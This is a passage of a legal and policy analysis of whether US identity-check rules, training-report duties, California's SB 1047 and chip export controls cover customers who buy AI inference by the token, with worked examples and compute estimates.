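The preamble partly supports this argument. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a provider need not verify a US account holder unless the account gains a foreign beneficial owner or the holder resells the account "or a portion of the Account" to a foreign person. Order 13984's reference to foreign sub-lessees also supports the argument, since one could describe a token buyer as subletting the chips for a few seconds.

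However, "in part" more naturally refers to quantity. A company that rents 100 servers and sublets ten of them has resold IaaS in part. So has a company that divides one server into twenty virtual machines, because each tenant can still install software. For foreign resellers this is nearly the only possible reading, since what they provide to the third party must be "IaaS products". The definition for other resellers is a little looser, so providing "those products" in part could mean providing one component of a server. But under that reading, an online bookshop on rented servers would also be a reseller, because it uses some of their processing to answer each visitor.

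Even if "in part" did make the host a reseller, the host would have few people to identify. It would have to write a customer identification program (CIP), but the program would apply only to customers, who by definition hold IaaS accounts. An account that provides only tokens is not an IaaS account, so the program would not apply to the host's token buyers.

The preamble's remark about reselling a portion of an account would require a check on the account's customer, which is the host, so it does not fill this gap. The draft regulation has no matching clause, although it exempts only accounts opened "for use by" a US person, and that exemption might not cover an account opened for other people's use. Commerce cites the order's reference to sub-lessees to justify treating US resellers as providers. Unlike a sub-lessee, who takes over the use of the thing leased, a token buyer never controls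 a machine.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to clarify in the final rule who counts as a reseller. It said a company that buys server capacity to build a cloud application should not count if users can upload information but cannot run their own software. That description fits an inference host almost exactly. The Coalition also wanted to limit the term to companies that resell with the provider's express authorization. This would be a mistake, because it would exempt anyone who resells server capacity without telling the provider, and an attacker would probably prefer to rent from such a company.

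The Coalition also complained that the draft does not define "reseller", but the draft does define it, as a person who maintains a reseller account. The Coalition's other complaint, that the draft gives no guidance on when a product built from rented servers stops being a resale, is fair. The software condition in the IaaS definition suggests that the resale stops when the buyer can no longer run their own software. Under this test, a host that rents servers and sells space on them for customers' own containers would be a reseller.

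### One request from end to end

Suppose a developer in São Paulo buys $20 of credit from a US model router and sends a request to an open-weight model. The router forwards the request to a US inference host. The host runs the model on GPU servers in Virginia that it rents from a US cloud provider, which leases them from their owner, another US company.

| Transaction | Whom the seller would have to identify | Clause of the proposed rule |
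|---|---|---|
| Router sells tokens to the developer | Nobody: the developer is foreign but does not hold an IaaS account | § 7.301, definitions of "customer", "IaaS account" and "IaaS product" |
| Host sells tokens to the router | Nobody, for the same reason | § 7.301, the same definitions |
| Cloud provider rents servers to the host | The host: the provider determines whether the host and its beneficial owners are US persons, and verifies any who are foreign | § 7.302(d)(1) and (2) |
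| Chip owner leases machines to the cloud provider | The cloud provider, in the same way | § 7.302(d)(1) and (2); the cloud provider is also a reseller under § 7.301 |

The model's developer does not appear in the table, because it sells nothing in this chain.

If the host and its beneficial owners all turn out to be US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the host's cloud account. So a foreign person could send a request through four American companies without any of them having to verify a foreigner's identity. If one of the host's founders lived in Canada, was not a US citizen or permanent resident, and owned 30 percent of the company, the cloud provider would have to verify the founder's identity, but still not that of the developer in São Paulo.

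The access records would not lead to the developer either. The IP addresses a cloud provider would log for a foreign host belong mostly to the host's engineers and systems. Token requests reach the host from the router's servers, so even a log of that traffic would not normally show the developer's IP address in São Paulo. An investigator who started with the server in Virginia would have to ask the cloud provider for the host's name, then ask the host for the router's name, and then ask the router for whatever information it had chosen to collect about the developer.

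The first two rows would change if tokens counted as IaaS. The router would have to identify and verify the developer, and the host would have to establish whether the router and its owners were US persons. The host would not have to identify the router's customers, because each seller is responsible for its own. Section 7.302(b) allows a router to adopt a supplier's CIP, which could help a small router with one supplier more than a large router with many. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to Stripe, the payments company that has agreed to acquire it. A router of that size would probably write its own CIP rather than adopt one of its suppliers'.

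### Where the proposal applies

Section 7.302 places the basic duty on a "U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products". The duty applies only if the provider is a US person that offers IaaS and the product either belongs to a US person or operates within the United States.

An American company that rents out its own servers in Frankfurt meets both tests, because it is a US provider selling a US product. An American company that sublets Norwegian-owned servers in Norway is a US provider, but its product is not a US product. A Norwegian company with servers in Virginia sells a US product but may not be a US provider. This is unclear because "US person" includes anyone located in the United States, and the draft does not explain when a company is located there. A sales office in New York might be enough.

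Many inference sellers are clearly American. Together AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lists its owner and operator as Together Computer, Inc., a Delaware corporation, which makes it a US person wherever its machines are. OpenRouter runs its service from offices in New York, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026). Both companies' token sales would fall outside the 2024 proposal because of what they sell, which does not meet the IaaS definition, and not because of their nationality. Together AI also sells hosting, fine-tuning and training services, some of which could meet that definition.

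### Changing one fact at a time

A host that buys its own chips has no cloud provider to identify it. The third and fourth rows of the table, which contain every identity check in the chain, no longer apply. A data center landlord that supplied only space, power and cooling would not have to check the host either, since those are not computing resources. The proposal would therefore require less identification when a host has invested millions in hardware than when it rents a few servers by the hour.

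Companies with their own chips often rent some of them out, which makes them IaaS providers for the customers who rent them. If one account covers both chip rental and inference, someone who buys only tokens could face an identity check, as with a code-execution sandbox. Genesis Cloud's *Inference Service Terms* add inference, as an optional trial feature, to the general terms under which the company also rents out dedicated servers. A US company that combined the two this way could avoid having to check customers who buy only tokens by offering them a separate account.

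A US cloud provider would have to run the full identity check on a foreign host that rents from it. If the host sold only tokens, it would be an ordinary foreign customer, and its users would remain unidentified. If it also sublet servers, it would be a foreign reseller, and § 7.303 would require the provider to ensure that the host ran a customer identification program (CIP) for the customers renting those servers.

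The US provider would therefore need to know what its foreign customer sells. BSA told Commerce that American providers cannot see into a reseller's environment. That is a reasonable objection to monitoring a reseller's behavior, but it is easier to find out whether a host rents out the servers, because the provider can ask or check the host's price list. The greater risk is that a cautious provider, facing penalties for a mistake, would require every foreign host to check its customers' identities. Token buyers would then have to identify themselves under a contract even though the rule did not require it.

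If an American host expands abroad through a branch, the branch is part of the US company and counts as a US person. If it sets up a subsidiary under Irish law instead, the subsidiary is a foreign person, so a US cloud provider would have to identify it as a foreign customer even if the provider and the parent company were both in California. Neither the branch nor the subsidiary would have to identify people who bought only tokens.

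The distinction matters more for companies that rent out servers. A foreign subsidiary would not count as a US IaaS provider, but it could still be a foreign reseller if it rented out its parent's servers through an IaaS account with the parent. The parent would then have to make sure the subsidiary checked its customers' identities. If the subsidiary instead owned servers outside the United States and dealt directly with its customers, neither the seller nor the product would count as American. The draft does not address resale within a corporate group, so a multinational could change its duties by choosing which subsidiary owns the machines and signs the contracts.

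When a foreign host rents foreign-owned servers abroad from a foreign cloud provider, the 2024 proposal does not apply to that part of the chain. An American router could still send requests to that host, because the router sells only tokens. The proposal would still not apply to the host's part of the chain if an American company had developed the open-weight model, because the territorial tests concern the IaaS provider and its product. Customers could therefore avoid identity checks on US hosts by moving to foreign ones.

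If the developer lived in Ohio instead of São Paulo, nothing in the table would change, because the router and the host would not have to ask about a token buyer's nationality. Nationality would matter only if tokens counted as IaaS, and the router would then have to establish that the developer was a US person before applying the exemption.

### What routers and hosts ask for now

No rule is in force, so inference sellers largely decide for themselves what information to collect. Under OpenRouter's terms, most features require an account, and a new user may have to give an email address or other contact information. Users must be at least 18. They can buy $5 to $25,000 of credit per transaction, through Stripe or from a cryptocurrency wallet through Coinbase. The terms prohibit false identities and multiple accounts but do not require users to prove who they are when they register.

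OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the collection of registration and transaction details, IP addresses, location data and logs, which overlap with the minimum data that the 2024 proposal would require. The proposal would also require a street address and telephone number, information about the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and identity verification. OpenRouter deletes an account's personal data at the user's request unless it has a legal or business need to keep them, but the proposal would require providers to keep a foreign customer's identity records for at least two years after the account closes.

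OpenRouter also has some practical interest in where its users are, because some model providers exclude certain countries or organizations. Its terms forbid users from getting around those limits with a proxy or a virtual private network. It tries to tell the model provider which country a request came from, but warns that it cannot always do so accurately. Its terms also let it ask users for information or certifications showing that they comply with a particular model's terms. It could use this clause to request identity documents only from users of that model.

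Genesis Cloud's inference terms cover how the company handles prompts and contain no separate identity check. The company keeps prompts and answers only in memory, and only while it processes a request. If a host with this policy verified its customers, it could tell an investigator who held an account but not what that person had asked the model to do.

The router may also have no account records for some people in the chain. OpenRouter forbids customers from reselling API access, but lets them build its service into their own products and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow the model terms. If the developer in São Paulo runs a chatbot with 5,000 users, the router has an account for the developer but may have no information about the users who write the prompts.

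## Why rules triggered by training miss inference

Besides the identity checks, the 2024 proposal would require a training report, depending on what a foreign customer's purchase leads to. Such a duty could in principle cover people the identity checks miss, but this one would leave out nearly all inference customers because answering a prompt does not train a model.

### What a provider would report

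Under § 7.308 in AGORA's copy of the draft, a US IaaS provider would file a report whenever it has "knowledge" of a covered transaction. A transaction is any actual or proposed transfer of value. It is covered if it is by, for or on behalf of a foreign person and "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model of concern. A transaction can also become covered later. In one of the draft's examples, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign company, then learns partway through that the model will be more capable than planned.

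The knowledge standard comes from US export regulations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and the government can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts. A provider therefore could not escape the duty by refusing to look at its own billing records.

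"Could result" is very broad if taken literally, since anyone who rents enough chips could train a model on them. Order 14110 called for a report when a foreign person transacts with a provider "to train" such a model, which implies that training is the purpose of the transaction. Under the draft's wording, a cautious provider might report a foreign inference host that rents a huge cluster and has no plan to train anything. Even then, the report would name the host but not its users.

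A large AI model of concern must have certain technical characteristics and be able to help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws or tricking people into giving up passwords. A model can qualify by meeting the draft's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Commerce left the exact technical conditions to later interpretive rules. It suggested they might include the computing power used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but it proposed no threshold.

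The provider would have 15 days to file. Its report would include:

- much the same identifying details that a CIP would collect from a foreign customer;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and completion dates, and the type of chip;
- how the customer protects the trained weights, and any breaches in the last four years that exposed weights or source code.

Foreign resellers would send the same report to their US supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would have to pass it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The supplier would also have to suspend a reseller that failed to correct a violation.

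Much of this information is available only from the customer. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to let providers meet the duty by relying on customers' certifications about their models. That would be cheap, but a customer could sign a false certification. Under the knowledge standard, a provider could hardly rely on a certification that its own usage records contradicted.

### What counts as training

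The draft defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Ordinary inference leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next customer gets the same model.

Researchers call it "in-context learning" when a model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. If a customer includes twenty translated sentences to show the style they want, the model has arguably learned from data, and the draft does not require learning to change the weights. But the report must include a run's completion date and the security of the "trained model weights", and a prompt produces no new weights. If prompts with examples counted as training, a great deal of everyday use would count as training.

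A phrase in the preamble also points toward inference, but it looks like loose drafting, much like the preamble's remark about domain name resolution. In its passage on enforcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is a violation not to report a transaction that might result in a customer "obtaining or using" a large AI model of concern, and inference customers do use models. However, the draft regulation penalizes failure to file required reports, and § 7.308 requires them only for training. The enforcement passage also refers to a "covered IaaS transaction", so a token sale would still have to count as IaaS.

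Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it counts as training under the definition, however small the job. Whether a provider would have to report it depends on the model. If Commerce based the technical conditions on pre-training, a fine-tuned copy of a qualifying model would probably qualify too, because it shares the same pre-training. A foreign customer who rented a few GPUs for an afternoon to make a large open-weight model better at writing insurance letters could then trigger a report, while one who spent $10 million on tokens from the same model would not.

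Who would report is less clear when the customer uses a fine-tuning API. Section 7.308 requires IaaS providers to report, and a fine-tuning API is probably not IaaS. But two of the draft's examples involve a "U.S. person" that trains a model for a foreign company, and neither mentions renting out servers. Commerce may have assumed that the US company was an IaaS provider, or it may have wanted to cover anyone who trains models for foreigners. If the API's host rents its servers from a cloud provider, that deal might also be a transaction "on behalf of" the foreign customer, but the cloud provider would have to know what that customer was doing.

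### Whether distillation would be reportable

To distill a model, a foreign developer might send ten million prompts to an inference host, save the answers, and train a smaller model on them elsewhere. The host performs only inference. If the developer rents servers from a US cloud provider for the training, that provider would have to report, provided it knows enough and the new model qualifies. If the developer trains on its own chips in its own country, nobody would have to report.

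Arguably, the host should report the token sale itself. The sale is a transfer of value that could result in the training of another model, and the draft does not require the training to happen on the seller's machines. One of its examples even covers an equity investment made partly in computing credits.

This argument is too broad, because a sale of books or photographs could also result in training. In all four of the draft's examples, the US company either supplies the computing power or does the training. A token seller does neither, and it would not know the dates, the chips or the number of operations that the report requires. A company that sells only tokens would have no duty to report anyway, because it is not an IaaS provider.

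A large cloud company that both rents out servers and sells tokens is a harder case because it is an IaaS provider, and § 7.308 does not expressly limit its duty to IaaS sales. If it knew that a foreign customer was buying answers to train a large model, it might report the sale to be safe. The better reading is still that token sales are not covered, but a final rule would need to exclude them expressly.

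The distilled model might also be too small to qualify. A dual-use foundation model has "tens of billions" of parameters, so a model with 8 billion falls short, however well it imitates a larger one. Commerce could still include it by using different technical conditions, since the draft allows for models with other "technical parameters of concern".

### How far inference is from the training threshold

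Order 14110, which is no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication or an addition (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of that size would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Export controls instead use total processing performance, which adds up the power of the chips themselves.

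Suppose a model has 37 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token (many large models use only some of their parameters at a time). A common approximation is two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, which gives 2 × 37 billion, or 7.4 × 10^10, operations per token. This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

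A billion tokens therefore take about 7.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one 1.35-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. At $2 per million tokens, they would cost $2,000, and a customer would have to spend about $2.7 billion to reach the threshold. Under the assumptions behind the 60,000-chip estimate, a billion tokens would occupy one chip for about four days, though inference often uses chips less efficiently than training does.

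Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, according to Rahman and Tajdari, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter. The table applies these ratios to other cases. The token counts and the 8-billion-parameter model are illustrative assumptions.

| Activity | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One customer buys a billion tokens from the 37-billion-parameter model | 7.4 × 10^19 | 1.35 million times less |
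| One customer buys 10 billion tokens for distillation | 7.4 × 10^20 | 135,000 times less |
| The customer trains an 8-billion-parameter model once on those 10 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^20 | about 210,000 times less |
| A developer trains the 37-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times less |
| A host serves a trillion tokens a day from that model for a year | 2.7 × 10^25 | about 4 times less |

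On these assumptions, even the model's original training would fall below the threshold. The host would perform about eight times as many operations in a year as the training required, but it would spread them over all its customers, and none of those operations would count toward a training run.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Commerce would have to lower it more than a millionfold to cover a customer who buys a billion tokens, and the rule would then also cover the training of very small models. The number of operations is also a poor guide to what an inference customer might do. An attacker who used 50 million tokens to search a program for security flaws would need about 3.7 × 10^18 operations, fewer than a company would need to translate its product manuals with a billion tokens.

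### What a cloud provider can tell without reading the data

A provider can report only the training it recognizes. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can usually work out the type and size of a large workload without seeing the customer's code or data. Billing records show how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use gives an estimate of how much computation the customer could have done.

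Providers also monitor power, network traffic and how busy the chips are, mainly to keep their systems running. A large training run in 2024 typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchanged data in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. Activity during inference usually varies. Heim and colleagues suggest comparing these signals with the customer's own description of the work and investigating doubtful cases. They cite classifiers with 95 percent accuracy, but warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

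Newer classifiers do better. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, using nine built-in readings such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and misclassified about 3 percent of the other work as training. But the program detected only 43 to 87 percent of disguised training when the evader had studied an earlier version of it and used a trick that the new version had not been trained on.

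Whoever controls the machine could also falsify its built-in readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Using open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was hardest to detect when small adapter updates were scattered among long stretches of inference. A detector built without examples of this pattern caught 48 to 88 percent of it. Adding a rule for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised that to at least 98 percent.

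*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from the power supply of a whole data center. During training, power use rises and falls about once per second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but only in simulations. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

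All this would help enforce a rule on training, but it does little to identify inference customers. A cloud provider with a good classifier could tell that a host is running inference, which means that no training report is due. Heim and colleagues exclude services offering pre-configured models from their definition of compute providers, and they have in mind large workloads on machines dedicated to one customer.

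When an inference host serves thousands of users on shared chips, the cloud provider could estimate the host's total workload from power and network readings, but not each user's share. It could not tell whether the total came from one heavy user or 5,000 light ones.

The host bills each account by the token, so it could estimate each account's operations with a single multiplication. That estimate would not show who holds the account or whether they are using the answers to train another model. It would also be incomplete for a customer who buys from several hosts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same limit for cloud providers, whose records cover only their own customers and are not combined across companies.

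### California's SB 1047

California legislators used a similar trigger in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists it as defunct. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Operators would have had to collect basic identifying information from these customers and assess whether they intended to train one.

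According to the National Law Review, covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, with a separate test for fine-tuned models. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, gives the minimum capacity of a cluster as 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

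Unlike the 2024 proposal, the California bill treated American and foreign customers the same. It would have required identification only from customers with very large amounts of computing power, whereas the federal checks would apply to a foreigner who rented one small server. An inference host with a large enough cluster would have had to identify itself to the operator even if it never trained a model, because the test was whether its resources were sufficient to train one. The host's users would not have met that test, since each uses a small share of the chips for a few seconds at a time.

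An earlier draft from the California Legislature came closer to covering inference. It would have required the operator to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, which is what an inference host does. But the procedures still applied only to customers with enough computing power to train such a model, so the operator would have assessed the host and learned nothing about the people buying tokens from it.

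## Whether US export controls reach inference

Export controls restrict the supply of certain goods, software and technical information to certain countries and people. A seller therefore has to know who the buyer is to tell whether it needs a license, even if the controls contain no rule about identifying customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US controls on advanced AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unlike the 2024 proposal, these controls are in force.

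### Why renting computing power was not an export

Until recently, using an American chip over the internet did not count as receiving it. The Commerce Department concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, the customer receives only a service, because the chip stays where it is.

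Commerce took a similar approach to software. If a company runs a program on a US server and foreigners use it remotely, no export takes place as long as they cannot download the program and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Pay-per-token access fits this description closely, because the host keeps the weights and the serving program and sends back only text. An answer containing unpublished instructions for making a controlled item might be controlled technology, but that would depend on what the model wrote, not on the sale of access.

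Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could rent advanced chips from a Malaysian data center without a license, but a supplier would have needed a license to sell it the same chips. US rules already required a license to supply such chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May that they should continue to apply for one. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia.

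### What the remote-access rule controls

The remote-access rule closes much of this gap by requiring a license for the chips instead of redefining remote use as an export. As Morrison Foerster describes the new § 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips within a country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to or for companies from listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Computing power counts as significant above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Commerce will review license applications case by case.

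If a data center buys its chips first and finds Chinese customers later, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer would then need a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also applies to chips built into a foreign-made product. Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use the exemption that US export rules often give foreign products containing only a small share of controlled American parts.

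The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Inference hosts with several sites often send each request to whichever site has spare capacity, so they could easily meet this description. A model router also spreads requests across sites, but the case for treating those sites as linked is weaker because they belong to separate companies that do not otherwise pool their machines.

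Data centers that already served companies from listed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals contestable, which is understandable because companies had two Commerce opinions to rely on.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show someone. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese online shop could rent a large number of chips in Singapore to rank its products, but its supplier would need a license if the shop used the chips to run a general-purpose language model.

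A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The license requirement could make it harder for a Brazilian inference host to buy chips, but the developer in São Paulo could still buy tokens from a host in Virginia.

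The host in Virginia probably falls outside the main part of the rule as well. The license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. A US data center that bought its chips in the United States does none of these things by taking on a Chinese customer. The preamble also describes the restrictions as applying to shipments to overseas data centers. The rule could therefore restrict a data center in Johor, Malaysia, while an identical one in Virginia could sell the same computing power to the same company, unless another export control or sanction prevented it.

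### Whether selling tokens provides access to computing power

If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia and uses them to run its own model, the rule applies even though no training takes place. Its coverage is much less clear if the company buys the same amount of inference by the token from a host that controls the chips.

The preamble describes the new control as covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a company from a listed country. Arguably, a host that runs a model on a customer's prompt uses its chips for that customer and gives the customer indirect access to them. Commerce's stated purpose partly supports this argument. The preamble's summary mentions only the training of advanced models, but a later passage addresses computing power for "training or running" them, including for cyber-espionage and weapons development. A spy agency's contractor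 could use a model for such work without knowing which chips it runs on.

The exemption for recommender systems is also some evidence that the rule extends beyond training. Companies train these systems and then run them constantly to rank new items for each visitor, so the exemption would be partly unnecessary if running models never counted. But it does not show that buying tokens counts, because even if it didn't, the exemption would still be useful to a Chinese retailer that rents chips to run its own system.

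The main argument against coverage is that the preamble is about access to computing power, while a token buyer receives answers. "Indirect" more naturally describes a Chinese company renting chips through a subsidiary or a middleman, such as a Singapore reseller. That company would control what the chips do despite having no contract with the data center. A token buyer controls only the prompt and a few settings.

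In its older opinions, Commerce treated access to computing capacity and remote use of hosted software as separate questions, which supports this narrower interpretation. So does the new rule's stated aim, which is to stop companies from getting around chip controls. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows Commerce's earlier position but does not fully reverse it. If Commerce meant to restrict the use of hosted models too, it would be changing its policy on software as well as on chips.

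The narrower interpretation is more convincing for ordinary pay-per-token accounts, but the argument for leaving them out of the 2024 proposal is stronger. That proposal applies only if customers can run software of their own choosing, whereas the preamble to the remote-access rule uses the looser phrase "to or for" a company. Dedicated endpoints would be harder to classify. If a host reserved 1,000 chips for a Chinese company, let it choose the model and charged by the token, the billing method would be a poor reason to treat the arrangement differently from a rental. Commerce is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, so inference hosts can ask it to clarify whether the rule covers inference.

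### How many tokens the threshold represents

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, without counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so it takes about 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 334 would be enough.

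A cluster of 758 H100s is modest for training. It would take about eight months to train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and about 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. Both figures use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 60,000 chips for a run of 10^26 operations.

The same cluster is large for inference. On those assumptions, one H100 processes about 2,900 tokens per second with the 37-billion-parameter model, so 758 of them process 2.2 million per second, or 190 billion per day. This rough calculation treats processing input and generating output as equally demanding. Generating output is usually slower, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time moving data from memory.

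The table compares this capacity with some possible customers. Their token use is an assumption, chosen to be high for a single agent.

| Use of the 37-billion-parameter model | Tokens per second | H100s needed | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads and writes 100 tokens per second without stopping | 100 | 0.03 | 0.005% |
| A customer buys 10 billion tokens for distillation over 30 days | 3,900 | 1.3 | 0.2% |
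| The same customer buys them all in one day | 116,000 | 40 | 5% |
| A host serves a trillion tokens per day to all its customers | 11.6 million | 4,000 | 530% |

About 22,000 such agents could run at once before reaching the threshold. If the chips were only a quarter as efficient in practice, about 5,500 could run, still far more than a criminal group would need to search a company's software for flaws. At $2 per million tokens, one agent would cost about $6,300 per year, and a customer using all 2.2 million tokens per second would pay about $380,000 per day.

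A company's use could still matter under the rule if it were added to that of other companies. The preamble refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", but Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to power supplied to companies, in the plural, and suggests that operators consider using separate machines for customers from listed countries. If the threshold applies to combined use, a host that serves a trillion tokens per day would reach it once those customers accounted for about a fifth of its traffic. With chips a quarter as efficient, about a twentieth would be enough.

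TPP is also difficult to apply to shared chips because it measures what chips can do rather than how much anyone uses them. Suppose a host in Malaysia serves a model from 2,000 H100s and Chinese companies send 1 percent of the requests. If the host counts only their share of the work, they use the equivalent of 20 chips, well below the threshold. If it counts every chip that might answer them, the total is 2,000, far above the threshold. The first method makes more sense for customers buying tokens, while the second is closer to how one would count chips in a rented cluster. This also suggests that TPP is better suited to hardware rental than to inference.

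### Checking where customers come from

The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters would have to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in listed countries. Tang describes a stronger requirement, under which overseas data centers that serve companies from those countries have to identify their end users. The difference matters for inference because a data center's customer may be an inference host several companies removed from the end user who typed the prompt.

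Because the rule's license requirement depends partly on what a company knows, every supplier in the chain has a reason to question its customers. A chip exporter can ask a Malaysian data center which companies it will serve, and the data center can ask an inference host the same. If the rule covers token sales, the host would need to find out where its larger corporate customers are headquartered and who their ultimate parents are. An email address and a card number may not reveal this, especially if a Chinese company buys through a subsidiary in Singapore.

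The remote-access rule, unlike the 2024 proposal, depends more on where a company is headquartered than on who the individual customers are. Neither a Chinese citizen in Canada who buys tokens for a hobby nor a student in Shanghai is a company headquartered in China, although other export restrictions might apply to either of them. A host could therefore comply by checking large business accounts closely and leaving most personal accounts alone.

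Commerce has also made know-your-customer checks a condition for selling some chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, moved certain exports to China from a policy of denial to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the conditions require an exporter to make the final recipient of the chips screen its own customers and end users, so that unauthorized parties do not gain remote access. The main concern is people on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries.

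If the recipient is a Chinese inference host, a broad reading of "end users" could include people who buy tokens from it. As with the remote-access rule, it is unclear whether buying tokens counts as remote access to a chip. Either way, a US condition could require a Chinese data center to screen its users, even though no final US rule places a comparable general duty on an inference host in California.

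### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025 and argued that the existing controls on physical exports let China use American technology through the cloud. The bill is not law, though Tang reported in November 2026 that it had passed the House.

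The remote-access rule restricts cloud services indirectly, through the chips that data centers import. A statute that put remote access under export controls would give Commerce stronger legal authority over the service, and possibly over data centers inside the United States, to which the current rule barely applies. It would also leave the 2009 and 2014 opinions with little legal weight.

Even then, Commerce would have to decide what an inference customer is accessing. Someone who rents a server has remote access to its chips in any ordinary sense, but an inference customer could be said to have access to the chip, to the model, or only to a service that uses both. If the chip is the controlled item, the law would have the same difficulty as the remote-access rule. Inference customers would be much easier to cover if the model were the controlled item, but Commerce would first need to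 control models, and it has just abandoned its attempt to do so.

### The abandoned control on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new category of controlled item, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models.

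Commerce never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in the same document that created the remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that the November 2026 rule removed, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* marks the Diffusion Rule as defunct.

The category applied to weights, so a company would have needed a license to send a copy of a controlled model to certain foreign data centers. Someone who sent the model prompts through an API would not have received a copy. Commerce addressed this case explicitly in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidelines were for "validated end users" (VEUs), data center operators that Commerce had approved to receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

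These operators could not train a controlled model in most countries without permission, or train one as IaaS for companies from those countries. They could fine-tune one using up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training. The guidelines state that API access to AI models and IaaS access for AI inference "are not prohibited". Commerce would prohibit them only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

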